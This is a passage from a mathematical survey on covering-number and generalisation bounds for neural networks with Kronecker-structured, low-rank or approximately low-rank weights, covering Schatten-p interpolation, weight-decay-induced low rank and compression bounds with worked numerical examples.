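The following bounds are for covering the set of Kronecker products of two 32 by 32 matrices, each with Frobenius norm at most 1, in Frobenius norm at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Method | Metric entropy at $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|
| Lower bound with one factor fixed | 2,360 |
| Direct nets for the two factors | 8,400 |
| Rearrangement and Candès and Plan's lemma | 9,200 |
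| Polynomial images, by Zhang and Kileel | 68,600 |
| Unrestricted matrices, upper bound | 3,570,000 |

The difference identity, the rearrangement, the low-rank lemma and the theorem on polynomial images are published results. The figure of 8,400 combines the identity with the standard volume bound. The bounds for low-rank factors, for two-factor sums with a spectral-norm limit and for an arbitrary core tensor are also short derivations from published results, but none of them is a theorem in the papers named here.

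### Earlier use in dictionary learning

Work on dictionary learning used these covering numbers before work on neural networks did. Dictionary learning looks for an $m\times p$ matrix, the dictionary, such that a combination of a few of its columns approximates each data vector. For data with several axes, such as images recorded at many wavelengths, the dictionary can be a Kronecker product with one factor $D_k$ of size $m_k\times p_k$ for each axis. Shakeri and colleagues give the example of images with 1024 by 1024 pixels and 32 wavelengths. A square unstructured dictionary for these images would have about $10^{15}$ entries, while three square factors have about 2.1 million in total.

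Gribonval and colleagues bound the difference between a dictionary's average cost on $N$ samples and its expected cost, for all dictionaries in a class at once. Their proof needs only a single net because the cost is Lipschitz in the dictionary. If the covering number is at most $(C/\varepsilon)^h$, the bound is of order $\sqrt{h\ln N/N}$. An unstructured dictionary has $h=mp$, and a Kronecker-structured one has $h=\sum_km_kp_k$. With two 32 by 32 factors, $h$ falls from 1,048,576 to 2,048, and the bound shrinks by a factor of about 23.

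Shakeri and colleagues instead study how many samples guarantee that the cost has a local minimum close to the dictionary that generated the data. They show that $\max_k m_kp_k^3/\varepsilon_k^2$ samples suffice, up to constants, where $\varepsilon_k$ is the permitted Frobenius error in factor $k$. For an unstructured dictionary, they cite earlier work showing that $mp^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples suffice. With $m=p=1{,}024$ and two 32 by 32 factors, $m_kp_k^3$ is about one million and $mp^3$ is about one trillion.

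That comparison overstates the saving, because the two errors refer to different matrices. By the difference identity, an error in one factor is multiplied by the Frobenius norms of the other factors, and a factor with $p_k$ unit-length columns has norm $\sqrt{p_k}$. Restating the result of Shakeri and colleagues for the error in the whole dictionary multiplies it by $2^KK^2p$. The table gives the orders for the whole dictionary, with the error set to 1. It omits constants, logarithms and the multiplier $2^KK^2$, which is 16 for two factors.

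| Number of samples | Unstructured | Kronecker-structured |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for any method | $mp^2\approx 1.1$ billion | $p\sum_km_kp_k\approx 2.1$ million |
| Sufficient, one product | $mp^3\approx 1.1$ trillion | $p\max_km_kp_k^3\approx 1.1$ billion |
| Sufficient, sum of $r$ products | | $rp^2\sum_km_kp_k\approx 2.1r$ billion |

Ghassemi and colleagues derive the result for sums by inserting their covering numbers into the deviation bound of Gribonval and colleagues. Shakeri and colleagues instead bound how fast the cost function changes as each Kronecker factor varies separately, without using covering numbers. This removes a factor of $\sqrt{\ln N}$ from the deviation bound. Their proof also requires the nonzero coefficients to form blocks, an assumption that Ghassemi and colleagues do not need.

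In this example, the sufficient numbers for Kronecker-structured dictionaries are 500 to 1,000 times the necessary one. Ghassemi and colleagues leave open whether the upper bound, the lower bound or both are loose. The results are also local, so an algorithm that converges to a local minimum must start close enough to the true dictionary.

### Whole networks as polynomial images

The nonlinear functions between layers prevent a deep network's outputs from being linear in each weight matrix. Zhang and Kileel treat networks whose nonlinear functions are rational (ratios of polynomials), so on a fixed set of training inputs, every output is a rational function of the weights. The set of all possible outputs has dimension at most the number of weights $P$, and a version of the slicing theorem applies to the whole network at once.

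For fully connected networks with $L$ layers, largest width $D$ and rational functions of degree at most $s$, they bound the Rademacher complexity by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{P\,L\,\ln(sD)}{N}},$$

when the final outputs and the loss are bounded and the loss is Lipschitz. The proof needs no limit on any weight matrix and no limit on the inputs. Zhang and Kileel extend the method to networks with the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, by approximating them with rational networks.

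This proof also works for Kronecker-structured weights with one change. Each weight is a product of $K$ parameters, or a sum of such products, so the degree of the outputs in the parameters rises by at most a factor of $K$. The degree appears only inside a logarithm, while $P$ falls from the number of weights to the number of entries in the factors. This gives a bound for deep Kronecker networks with rational functions, even when the terms of a sum are unbounded.

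For ten layers of width 1,024 without additive constants, $s=3$ and 10 million examples, the square root is about 9.2 with unrestricted weights and 0.41 when every layer is a Kronecker product of two 32 by 32 matrices. The Kronecker structure therefore reduces the leading term by a factor of about 23, but the bound may still exceed 1 because the constant in front of the square root is unspecified.

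## Covering matrices that are only approximately low rank

The covers for low-rank and Kronecker-structured matrices require the structure to hold exactly. Trained weight matrices usually have full rank, because their small singular values are rarely exactly zero. A bound based on rank is then no better than one that counts every entry. Ledent and colleagues replace the rank with the Schatten-$p$ quantity and cover the matrix by parametric interpolation, which treats large and small singular values differently.

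### The Schatten-$p$ quantity as a soft rank

The Schatten-$p$ quantity grows when the matrix is multiplied by a constant, and the rank does not. Dividing every singular value by the largest one removes this difference and gives the soft rank

$$r_p(A)=\sum_i\left(\frac{s_i}{s_1}\right)^p,$$

which lies between 1 and the rank. A matrix with ten singular values equal to 1 and 990 equal to 0.01 has rank 1,000, but its soft rank is 109 at $p=0.5$, 19.9 at $p=1$ and 10.1 at $p=2$. A large $p$ is not free, however, because the covering bound then depends more strongly on the scale of the weights and inputs.

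### Splitting at a threshold

The class to be covered consists of all $m\times d$ matrices $Z$ whose Schatten-$p$ quantity is at most $M^p$ and whose spectral norm is at most $s$. The training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ each have length at most $B$. For every $Z$ in the class, the net must contain a matrix whose output is within $\varepsilon$ of the output of $Z$ in every coordinate, at every training input.

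1. Choose a threshold $\tau$ and write $Z=Z_1+Z_2$, where $Z_1$ keeps the singular values above $\tau$ and $Z_2$ keeps the others.
2. Each singular value above $\tau$ contributes more than $\tau^p$ to a sum of at most $M^p$. The rank of $Z_1$ is therefore at most $M^p/\tau^p$.
3. The matrix $Z_2$ has at most $\min(m,d)$ nonzero singular values, none above $\tau$, so $\|Z_2\|_F^2\le\tau^2\min(m,d)$.
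4. Cover each part so that it contributes an output error of at most $\varepsilon/2$, and add the net points.

For $Z_1$, the usual count of factor entries gives an entropy of at most

$$(m+d)\,\frac{M^p}{\tau^p}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{12sB}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The same count would give a needlessly large bound for $Z_2$, which may have nearly full rank. Using its small norm instead requires a different kind of cover.

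### Covering by norm: Maurey's argument

Bartlett and colleagues derived their norm-based entropy bound from a lemma of Maurey, which approximates a combination of many vectors by an average of a few of them. Pisier published the lemma around 1980, and *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2023) credits Tong Zhang with applying it to this kind of problem in 2002.

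Let $U=\sum_i\alpha_iV_i$, where the $n$ vectors $V_i$ have length at most 1 and the coefficients are nonnegative with sum $\beta$.

1. Draw $k$ of the vectors independently, choosing $V_i$ with probability $\alpha_i/\beta$.
2. Average the draws and multiply by $\beta$. The expected result is exactly $U$.
3. Independent errors partly cancel, so the expected squared distance from $U$ is at most $\beta^2/k$.
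4. Some outcome must do at least as well as the expectation, so at least one such average lies within $\beta/\sqrt k$ of $U$.

There are at most $n^k$ sequences of draws. With $k=\lceil\beta^2/\varepsilon^2\rceil$, the averages form an $\varepsilon$-net whose entropy is at most $\lceil\beta^2/\varepsilon^2\rceil\ln n$, a bound that does not explicitly involve the dimension of the space.

Bartlett and colleagues cover the products $XA$ of a data matrix $X$ and a $d\times m$ weight matrix $A$ using building blocks made from the columns of $X$, rescaled to length 1. Each block places one rescaled column, with either sign, in one of the $m$ columns of the output, so there are $2dm$ blocks. If the column lengths of $A$ sum to at most $a$, the coefficients sum to at most $a\|X\|_F$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Maurey's lemma with $\beta=a\|X\|_F$ and $n=2dm$ then gives their entropy bound.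 With $d=m=1{,}000$ and $a\|X\|_F/\varepsilon=10$, a hundred draws are enough, and the entropy is at most 1,451.

If we limit the Frobenius norm of $A$ instead of the sum of its column lengths, that sum can be as large as $\sqrt m\,\|A\|_F$, which multiplies the entropy by $m$. Bartlett and colleagues limit the sum for this reason.

*Bridging the Gap* (2024) gives a simpler version for matrices whose entries have absolute values summing to at most $a$. It builds the net from matrices with a single nonzero entry, so the same finite net works for every data matrix of bounded norm. Maurey's lemma is still a standard tool, used for example in *Generalization Bounds for Equivariant Networks on Markov Data* (2025).

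For the tail $Z_2$, Ledent and colleagues use another norm-based theorem from Tong Zhang's 2002 paper. If $\|Z_2\|_F\le R$, the entropy at output accuracy $\varepsilon/2$ is at most

$$\frac{144\,R^2B^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log_2\!\left[\left(\frac{16RB}{\varepsilon}+7\right)mN\right].$$

This bound needs only the Frobenius norm and avoids the factor $m$, because it controls the largest coordinate of the error instead of the sum of its squared coordinates. Hidden layers need accuracy in the Euclidean norm, so Ledent and colleagues replace $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon/\sqrt m$ for those layers, which brings back a factor of $m^{p/(p+2)}$ in the final entropy.

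### Balancing the two parts

Lowering $\tau$ moves singular values into $Z_1$ and raises its rank, while raising $\tau$ makes the tail larger. Ignoring logarithms, the two entropies are equal when

$$\tau^{p+2}=\frac{M^p\varepsilon^2}{144\,B^2}\cdot\frac{m+d}{\min(m,d)}.$$

Substituting this value gives the covering bound of Ledent and colleagues,

$$\ln\mathcal N\le 24\left(\frac{MB}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}(m+d)^{\frac{2}{p+2}}\min(m,d)^{\frac{p}{p+2}}\log_2\Gamma,$$

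where $\Gamma$ is a polynomial in the dimensions, the norm limits, $N$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Since $\min(m,d)\le m+d$, the entropy is of order $(m+d)(MB/\varepsilon)^{2p/(p+2)}$ up to logarithms.

Writing $M^p=r\,s^p$, with $r$ the limit on the soft rank, turns this into

$$(m+d)\;r^{\frac{2}{p+2}}\left(\frac{sB}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}.$$

Raising $p$ lowers the soft rank but increases the exponent of $sB/\varepsilon$. The user can choose $p$ after training, and the best value depends on the singular values and the required precision.

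Although $\|Z\|\le M$ always holds, a separate limit $s$ on the spectral norm is useful because, as Ledent and colleagues explain, it keeps the logarithm from becoming too large at small $p$. For example, a matrix with ten singular values equal to 1 and the rest zero has spectral norm 1, but $M=10^{1/p}$, which is $10^{100}$ at $p=0.01$. A factor of $\ln M$ would then be about 230.

The power of $1/\varepsilon$ is at most 1 for every $p$ up to 2, so Dudley's integral converges and the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, up to logarithms. The technique comes from earlier work by Ledent and Alves on matrix completion, the task of predicting a matrix's missing entries. They bounded the Rademacher complexity directly and interpolated between $p=0$ and $p=1$, because the available covering numbers gave vacuous bounds. For neural networks, the observations are outputs $Zx_i$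 instead of single entries, and covering numbers become useful.

### The limits $p=0$ and $p=2$

At $p=0$, $M^p$ bounds the rank, and the entropy is of order $(m+d)$ times the rank. This matches the count for exactly low-rank matrices.

At $p=2$, where $M$ limits the Frobenius norm, the main factor is

$$\frac{MB}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{(m+d)\min(m,d)}.$$

A purely norm-based cover gives an entropy of $M^2B^2/\varepsilon^2$, with no dependence on dimension outside the logarithm. The expression above is the geometric mean of this entropy and $(m+d)\min(m,d)$, which is between one and two times the number of entries. For a 1000 by 1000 matrix with $M=B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the norm-based factor is 100 and the interpolated factor is about 14,100. Ledent and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is slightly biased towards parameter counting. This bias does not matter when all weights are $1$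 or $-1$, because norm-based bounds, parameter counting and their bound then all require on the order of $md$ examples.

The mismatch comes from step 3, which lets all $\min(m,d)$ singular values of the tail be as large as $\tau$, even when the Schatten limit rules this out. Each singular value in the tail satisfies $s_i^2\le\tau^{2-p}s_i^p$, and therefore

$$\|Z_2\|_F^2\le\tau^{2-p}M^p.$$

With this estimate, the balanced threshold is $\tau=\varepsilon\sqrt{m+d}/(12B)$, and each part has an entropy, up to logarithms, of

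$$(m+d)^{1-p/2}\left(\frac{12MB}{\varepsilon}\right)^p.$$

At $p=0$ this factor is again $(m+d)$ times the rank, and at $p=2$ it is $144M^2B^2/\varepsilon^2$, the norm-based entropy. It is smaller than the corresponding factor from the original proof whenever the original factor is below $(m+d)\min(m,d)$, which is the only case of interest. This sharper estimate comes from a short modification of the proof by Ledent and colleagues and is not part of their theorem.

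### Dropping the tail

The tail of a matrix does not need to be covered if its singular values are small enough. Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, used this fact to cover a Frobenius ball in spectral norm. Their generalisation bound depends on how far all the layers must be perturbed at once to change the network's prediction, and it requires a spectral-norm net for each layer.

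If $\|Z\|_F\le R$, the $k$-th singular value is at most $R/\sqrt k$, so every singular value after the first $\lfloor 9R^2/\varepsilon^2\rfloor$ is below $\varepsilon/3$. Wei and Ma discard these values and cover the rest as a product of two thin matrices. With $d$ now denoting the larger side of the matrix, the entropy is at most

$$\frac{36\,d\,R^2\ln(9d)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a 1000 by 1000 matrix with $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the truncation keeps 900 singular values, and the bound is about 33 million. Counting all the entries instead gives a bound of 3.4 million. The truncated cover is smaller only when $\varepsilon$ is above roughly 0.4.

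A Schatten limit with smaller $p$ makes the truncation far more effective. Discard all singular values up to $\varepsilon/(2B)$, which changes any output by at most $\varepsilon/2$, and cover the rest to the same accuracy. The entropy is then at most

$$(m+d)\left(\frac{2MB}{\varepsilon}\right)^p\ln\!\left(1+\frac{12sB}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

In the truncation bound, the power of $1/\varepsilon$ is $p$, which is larger than the $2p/(p+2)$ from parametric interpolation. But the truncation bound has much smaller constants, and the logarithm in it does not contain the number of examples.

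### Singular values that decay as a power

A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with singular values $s_k=1/k^2$ has spectral norm 1 and rank 1,000, but its tenth singular value is only 0.01. The table uses this matrix with $B=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 60,000 training inputs. The interpolation column gives the sum of the entropies of the two parts at the balanced threshold of Ledent and colleagues, including all constants and logarithms.

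| $p$ | Schatten-$p$ quantity | Parametric interpolation | Dropping the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 9,600,000 | 9,600,000 |
| 0.25 | 61.8 | 8,400,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.49 | 2,310,000 | 321,000 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 1,730,000 | 231,000 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 2,090,000 | 315,000 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 7,020,000 | 4,150,000 |

Both bounds are smallest at $p \approx 0.72$. The Schatten-$p$ quantity keeps falling as $p$ rises, so the $p$ that gives the smallest soft rank does not give the smallest entropy bound. At $p \approx 0.72$, the interpolation bound is about half the 3.4 million for unrestricted matrices, and the bound from dropping the tail is about a fifteenth of that 3.4 million.

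Interpolation does badly here because its tail bound is large. The logarithm in that bound is about 34, compared with 4.8 for the low-rank part, and the bound also includes the factor of 144. The simplified form of the theorem, with its leading constant of 24, gives about 11 million at its best $p$, more than counting every entry. With these constants, covering the tail as in the original proof helps at $p=1$ only if the Schatten limit allows several hundred singular values above $\varepsilon/(2B)$, which can happen in much wider matrices. With the sharper tail estimate, $p=0.8$ and the best threshold, interpolation gives about 200,000, slightly less than dropping the tail.

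The best $p$ is larger when the singular values decay more slowly. With $s_k=1/k$, the best $p$ for interpolation is about 1.2, but the entropy is then about 5.5 million, which is worse than the bound that ignores the structure. Dropping the tail still gives an entropy of about 1.4 million, at $p$ near 1.05.

Even the smaller figures are loose for the matrix in the table. Only four of its singular values exceed 0.05, while the Schatten limit at $p=0.75$ allows 24. For a single net at a fixed $\varepsilon$, one can define the classes by the number of singular values above $\varepsilon/(2B)$ and take a union bound over that number, which gives an entropy of about 38,000. The Schatten quantity is more useful with Dudley's integral, which requires covers at every radius, because a single Schatten bound limits how many singular values can exceed any threshold.

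### Matrices close to a sum of Kronecker products

The interpolation argument also extends to matrices that are approximately sums of a few two-factor Kronecker products. Rearranging the entries of such a matrix gives an approximately low-rank matrix, whose singular values can be split at $\tau$. The part with singular values above $\tau$ corresponds to a sum of at most $M^p/\tau^p$ Kronecker products, where $M$ now bounds the Schatten-$p$ norm of the rearranged matrix, and the rearranged low-rank net covers this part. The norm-based cover still applies to the remainder because rearranging preserves Frobenius norms.

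Dropping the tail is less attractive in this case because rearranging can change the spectral norm. For 1024 by 1024 matrices with 32 by 32 factors, a safe threshold must be 32 times lower, which could leave many more Kronecker products to cover. This extension follows from the rearrangement and the two covers above, but it does not appear as a theorem in any of the papers named here.

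## Bounds for trained networks that lie near the structured class

A cover of a structured class gives a guarantee only for networks in that class. Extending the guarantee to a trained full-rank network requires a reason to expect its weights to lie near the class and an argument that transfers the guarantee from a nearby structured network.

### Weight decay on a product of matrices

Weight decay, the usual training penalty on the sum of squared weights, does not favour low rank in a single matrix, because it shrinks all singular values by the same factor. The preference for low rank appears when matrices multiply each other, as in the earlier theorem that links deep linear networks to the Schatten quantity at $p=2/L$. For an $m\times d$ matrix $A$ with singular values $s_i$, and $L$ factors with inner dimensions of at least $\min(m,d)$, the theorem gives

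$$\min_{B_L\cdots B_1=A}\;\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|B_\ell\|_F^2 \;=\; L\sum_i s_i^{2/L}.$$

*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) credits it to work by Shang and colleagues from 2020. In a 10-layer product, a singular value of 0.01 adds about 4.0 to the penalty and a singular value of 1 adds 10, so removing a small singular value lowers the penalty considerably.

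The case $L=2$ has a short proof. Let $A=PSQ^{\top}$ be the singular value decomposition. For any factorisation $A=B_2B_1$,

$$\sum_i s_i=\operatorname{tr}\big(P^{\top}B_2\,B_1Q\big)\le\|P^{\top}B_2\|_F\,\|B_1Q\|_F\le\|B_2\|_F\,\|B_1\|_F\le\tfrac12\big(\|B_2\|_F^2+\|B_1\|_F^2\big).$$

The steps use, in order, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the fact that $P$ and $Q$ have orthonormal columns, and the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. All of them are equalities when $B_2=P\sqrt S$ and $B_1=\sqrt S\,Q^{\top}$. The smallest possible penalty is therefore twice the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values.

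For larger $L$, every layer has singular values $s_i^{1/L}$ at the minimum. This affects covering bounds, which usually treat the layers separately. If the product has rank 10, so does every layer. But a small nonzero singular value of the product corresponds to a much larger one in each layer. For example, 0.01 in a 10-layer product becomes 0.63 in each layer. A product can therefore be very close to low rank while its layers are not.

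*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that the two-factor result also describes training before it finishes. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the difference between $B_2^{\top}B_2$ and $B_1B_1^{\top}$ shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the weight decay. When the difference reaches zero, the penalty on the factors equals the nuclear-norm penalty on the product. The paper also solves the simple case of a two-layer linear network with squared loss and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. There, weight decay of strength $\lambda$ lowers each singular value of the product from its unpenalised value $s$ to $s-\lambda$, or to zero if $s\le\lambda$. For example, if the unpenalised values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, then $\lambda=0.4$ reduces them to 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The same penalty on a single matrix would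 divide all five by 1.4 and leave the rank at 5.

### Nonlinear networks

A network with nonlinear functions between its layers has no single product matrix. In *Representation Costs in Data Science*, Ongie and Parhi (2026) study the smallest sum of squared weights with which a ReLU network of depth $L$ can represent a given function. They prove that this representation cost, raised to the power $L/2$, behaves like a norm except that it can violate the triangle inequality when $L>2$. The Schatten quantities with $p<1$ can also violate the triangle inequality, which is why minimizing them favours low rank. The average of two different rank-one matrices can have a larger Schatten quantity than either matrix. However, the theorem applies to whole functions and does not limit the rank of any weight matrix.

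Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, do obtain a limit for each matrix, from the way stochastic gradient descent (SGD) builds it:

1. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.
2. Each step multiplies the weight matrix by $1-2\mu\lambda$, where $\mu$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay, and adds the gradients of a batch of $b$ examples.
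3. After $n$ steps, the matrix is its old value times $(1-2\mu\lambda)^n$ plus a matrix of rank at most $bn$.
4. Choosing $n$ large enough to make the old part negligible shows that, late in training, the matrix divided by its norm lies within $\varepsilon$ of a matrix of rank at most

$$\frac{b\,\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2\mu\lambda}.$$

The theorem assumes nothing about the data, only that the ratio of the matrix's norms at successive steps tends to 1. The rank bound does not grow with the network's width. However, with the settings of one of the paper's experiments ($b=6$, $\mu=0.1$, $\lambda=0.008$) and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about 11,200, which exceeds the full rank of most layers in use.

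Their measurements agree with the predicted direction. In a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the average rank, counting only singular values above a thousandth of the largest, fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and more weight decay. Lower rank had only a marginal effect on test performance, so a bound that shrinks with the rank may depend on a property that contributes little to generalisation.

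Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, obtain a much smaller rank for two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss. If the gradient on every possible batch of size $b$ has norm at most $\eta$, the first weight matrix lies within $2b\eta/\lambda$ of a rank-one matrix. The proof compares batches that differ in one example. If all their gradients are zero, the weight matrix must equal a rank-one matrix that can be computed from any single example and whose rows are all multiples of that example's input. When inputs point in different directions, only the zero matrix satisfies this, so on realistic data the gradients can all be zero only if the weight matrix is zero. With batches of 32 and $\lambda=0.001$, the factor $2b/\lambda$ is 64,000, so bringing the bound down to 0.1 requires gradient norms below about 0.0000016.

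### Measurements on language models

Attention layers are a natural place to look for low rank in large models. They compare positions in a text using the product of a key matrix and a query matrix, and pass on information using the product of a value matrix and a projection matrix. Neither product has a nonlinear function between its factors, so the two-factor theorem applies directly.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured rank as the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. In a language model with 125 million parameters and in a vision transformer, this fraction fell as weight decay on the attention layers rose, and was noticeably lower at the common setting of 0.1 than without weight decay. In LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, the two factors were close to the balance at which their penalty equals the nuclear norm of their product. This shows that training penalised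 the nuclear norm, but not that the resulting rank was small.

More recent evidence is less favourable. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, repeated the measurement on OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters. More weight decay again lowered the rank, but the default of 0.1 left both the key-query and value-projection products close to the highest rank their shapes allow. At 1.0, the rank of the key-query product fell by about half, while the value-projection product stayed near full rank. In Llama-2 models, the value-projection rank hardly changed as weight decay increased to 1.0, but collapsed at higher values, along with performance.

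In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) tested this question by compressing trained language models. They trained the models with either ordinary weight decay or a nuclear-norm penalty on each weight matrix, which subtracts roughly the same amount from every singular value, and then replaced the matrices with low-rank factors. At 500 million parameters and an allowed loss increase of 4%, models trained with ordinary weight decay could be compressed by a factor of 1.14, and those trained with the nuclear-norm penalty by a factor of 1.89. Both factors are small compared with the 50-fold reduction in matrix entries from the rank-10 factors in the earlier examples.

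Their experiments with wrong labels offer more support for the link to generalisation. They trained networks with 15 million parameters on 3,000 images of handwritten digits, 60% of which had random labels. Compared with ordinary weight decay, the nuclear-norm penalty raised accuracy on clean test images by up to 17.8 percentage points, and the networks memorised fewer of the wrong labels.

Low rank may also suit some tasks better than others. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that language models may need to memorise rare words, which could rule out a low-rank solution, while classifying images into ten categories may not require such memorisation. For large language models trained with default weight decay, there is currently little basis for assuming a small rank in a bound. The rank or the decay of the singular values has to be measured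 for each network.

### Compression bounds

Suppose that a trained network $f$ does lie near a structured network $g$, for example the one obtained by dropping the small singular values of every layer. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) used this situation in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. As Suzuki and colleagues describe the method, it compresses the trained network by random projection and then applies a bound for the small class $\mathcal G$ that contains the compressed network. For a 1-Lipschitz loss, compression bounds have the form

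$$\text{expected loss of } g\;\le\;\text{training loss of } f+\|f-g\|_{\text{train}}+C\,\mathfrak R(\mathcal G),$$

where $\|f-g\|_{\text{train}}$ is the root-mean-square difference between the outputs on the training inputs, and $\mathfrak R(\mathcal G)$ is the Rademacher complexity of the small class.

The complexity term in the bound of Arora and colleagues is proportional to $1/(\hat r\sqrt N)$, where $\hat r$ is the permitted compression error. If $\hat r$ must shrink along with the bound, the best choice of $\hat r$ gives a rate of only $N^{-1/4}$. A classifier with a constant margin avoids this slow rate because a small fixed $\hat r$ does not change its decisions.

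The inequality bounds the expected loss of $g$, which nobody intended to use. It does not bound the loss of the original network $f$.

### Why closeness on the training data is not enough

The obvious way to reach $f$ is to add the difference between the two expected losses, which is at most $\|f-g\|_{\text{pop}}$, the root-mean-square difference over the whole data distribution. Compression controls the difference on the training inputs, but $f$ was fitted to those inputs and may differ much more from $g$ elsewhere. A uniform bound over the class $\mathcal F$ of possible trained networks gives, up to constants,

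$$\|f-g\|_{\text{pop}}^2\le\|f-g\|_{\text{train}}^2+\mathfrak R(\mathcal F).$$

The bound again depends on the complexity of the large class $\mathcal F$, and taking the square root makes this dependence worse. If $\mathcal F$ has covering dimension $D$, the extra term in the distance is of order $(D/N)^{1/4}$. For unrestricted networks, $D$ is the number of weights, so the result is vacuous for every overparameterised network.

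Truncating singular values is a special case, because its error is small at every input. Take a ReLU network without additive constants. Suppose every layer has spectral norm at most $R$, inputs have length at most $B$, and dropping singular values changes layer $\ell$ by $E_\ell$ in spectral norm. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so replacing the layers one at a time changes the output by at most

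$$B\,R^{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}E_\ell .$$

This holds for both new and training inputs, so the gap of $f$ is at most the gap of $g$ plus twice this amount. This argument gives a slow rate. If the singular values of $m\times m$ layers decay as $j^{-\alpha}$, keeping $r$ of them leaves an error of order $r^{-\alpha}$ and a complexity of order $\sqrt{rm/N}$. The best $r$ gives a bound of order $(m/N)^{\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$, which is $(m/N)^{1/3}$ at $\alpha=1$.

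### Bounding the difference between the two networks

Suzuki and colleagues avoid both problems by splitting the gap differently:

$$\text{GAP}(f)=\text{GAP}(g)+\big[\text{GAP}(f)-\text{GAP}(g)\big].$$

The usual bound for $\mathcal G$ covers $\text{GAP}(g)$. The bracket is the generalisation gap of a single function, the difference between the two losses. This function is small when $f$ and $g$ are close, so its average over the sample fluctuates little. Local Rademacher complexity, which counts only functions below a given size, turns this into a bound:

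1. Let $r_*$ be, up to constants, the radius at which the local complexity of the differences $f-g$ equals $r_*^2$. With high probability, all pairs of networks satisfy $\|f-g\|_{\text{pop}}^2\le2\big(\|f-g\|_{\text{train}}^2+r_*^2\big)$.
2. If the training distance is at most $\hat r$, the population distance is therefore at most $\rho=\sqrt{2(\hat r^2+r_*^2)}$.
3. A concentration inequality due to Talagrand, which takes the variance of the functions into account, bounds the bracket by the local complexity at radius $\rho$ plus smaller terms.

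If all outputs lie between $-M$ and $M$, with $M \ge 1$, the theorem states that for every $t\ge1$, with probability at least $1-3e^{-t}$,

$$\text{GAP}(f)\le2\,\mathfrak R(\mathcal G)+\sqrt{\frac{2Mt}{N}}+C\left[\dot{\mathfrak R}_\rho+\rho\sqrt{\frac tN}+\frac{1+tM}{N}\right],$$

where $\dot{\mathfrak R}_\rho$ is the local complexity of the differences in loss. The published statement prints the limit on the training distance as $\hat r^2$, but the proof uses $\hat r$.

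The improvement is large when $\mathcal F$ is of moderate size. With $D=20{,}000$, 10 million examples and $\hat r=0.05$, the naive transfer adds about 0.27 to the bound and the localised one adds about 0.004, ignoring constants and logarithms. The localised term is smaller because the local complexity is of order $\rho\sqrt{D/N}$.

The localised bound still depends on $\mathcal F$ through $r_*$. In this setting $r_*^2$ is of order $D/N$, so if $\mathcal F$ contains all networks of a given size, $r_*$ is again too large to be useful for an overparameterised network. The bound is useful only if the trained network belongs to a class that is already small, such as networks whose singular values decay at a known rate. The other way to treat decaying singular values is to cover such a class directly, by parametric interpolation or by dropping the tail of the singular values. This approach needs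 no compressed network.

### Singular values that decay in every layer

Suzuki and colleagues apply their theorem to networks in which the $j$-th singular value of every layer is at most $V_0\,j^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha>1/2$. The entropy of this class grows as $\varepsilon^{-1/\alpha}$, and the condition on $\alpha$ is exactly what makes Dudley's integral converge at zero. With $m_\ell$ the width of layer $\ell$, the leading term of their bound is a constant times

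$$M^{1-\frac{1}{2\alpha}}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\big(\sum_\ell m_\ell\big)\,K^{1/\alpha}\,\ln N}{N}},\qquad K=2LV_0R^{L-1}B.$$

This bound depends on the widths through their sum, the number of neurons, whereas a bound that counts weights depends on the sum of the products $m_\ell m_{\ell+1}$. This bound also decreases faster in $N$ than the one from the direct transfer. At $\alpha=1$, it falls as $N^{-1/2}$ instead of $N^{-1/3}$, up to logarithms.

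The decay rate $\alpha$ determines how much the norms matter. The table gives the square root, omitting $\ln N$, for a network with ten layers of width 1,000 and one output, with 10 million examples and $M=B=1$. For unrestricted weights, the value is 3.0.

| $\alpha$ | Spectral norms at most 1 ($V_0=R=1$) | Spectral norms at most 1.5 ($V_0=R=1.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.21 | 35.6 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 3.40 |
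| 2 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Limit of large $\alpha$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For large $\alpha$, each layer is almost rank one and the product of the norms hardly matters. Near $\alpha=1/2$, $K^{1/\alpha}$ approaches $K^2$, and the bound can exceed the one that counts every weight. The unspecified constant in the proof also grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1/2. Including $\ln N$ multiplies every entry by 4, so the table is useful for comparing decay rates but does not give guarantees.

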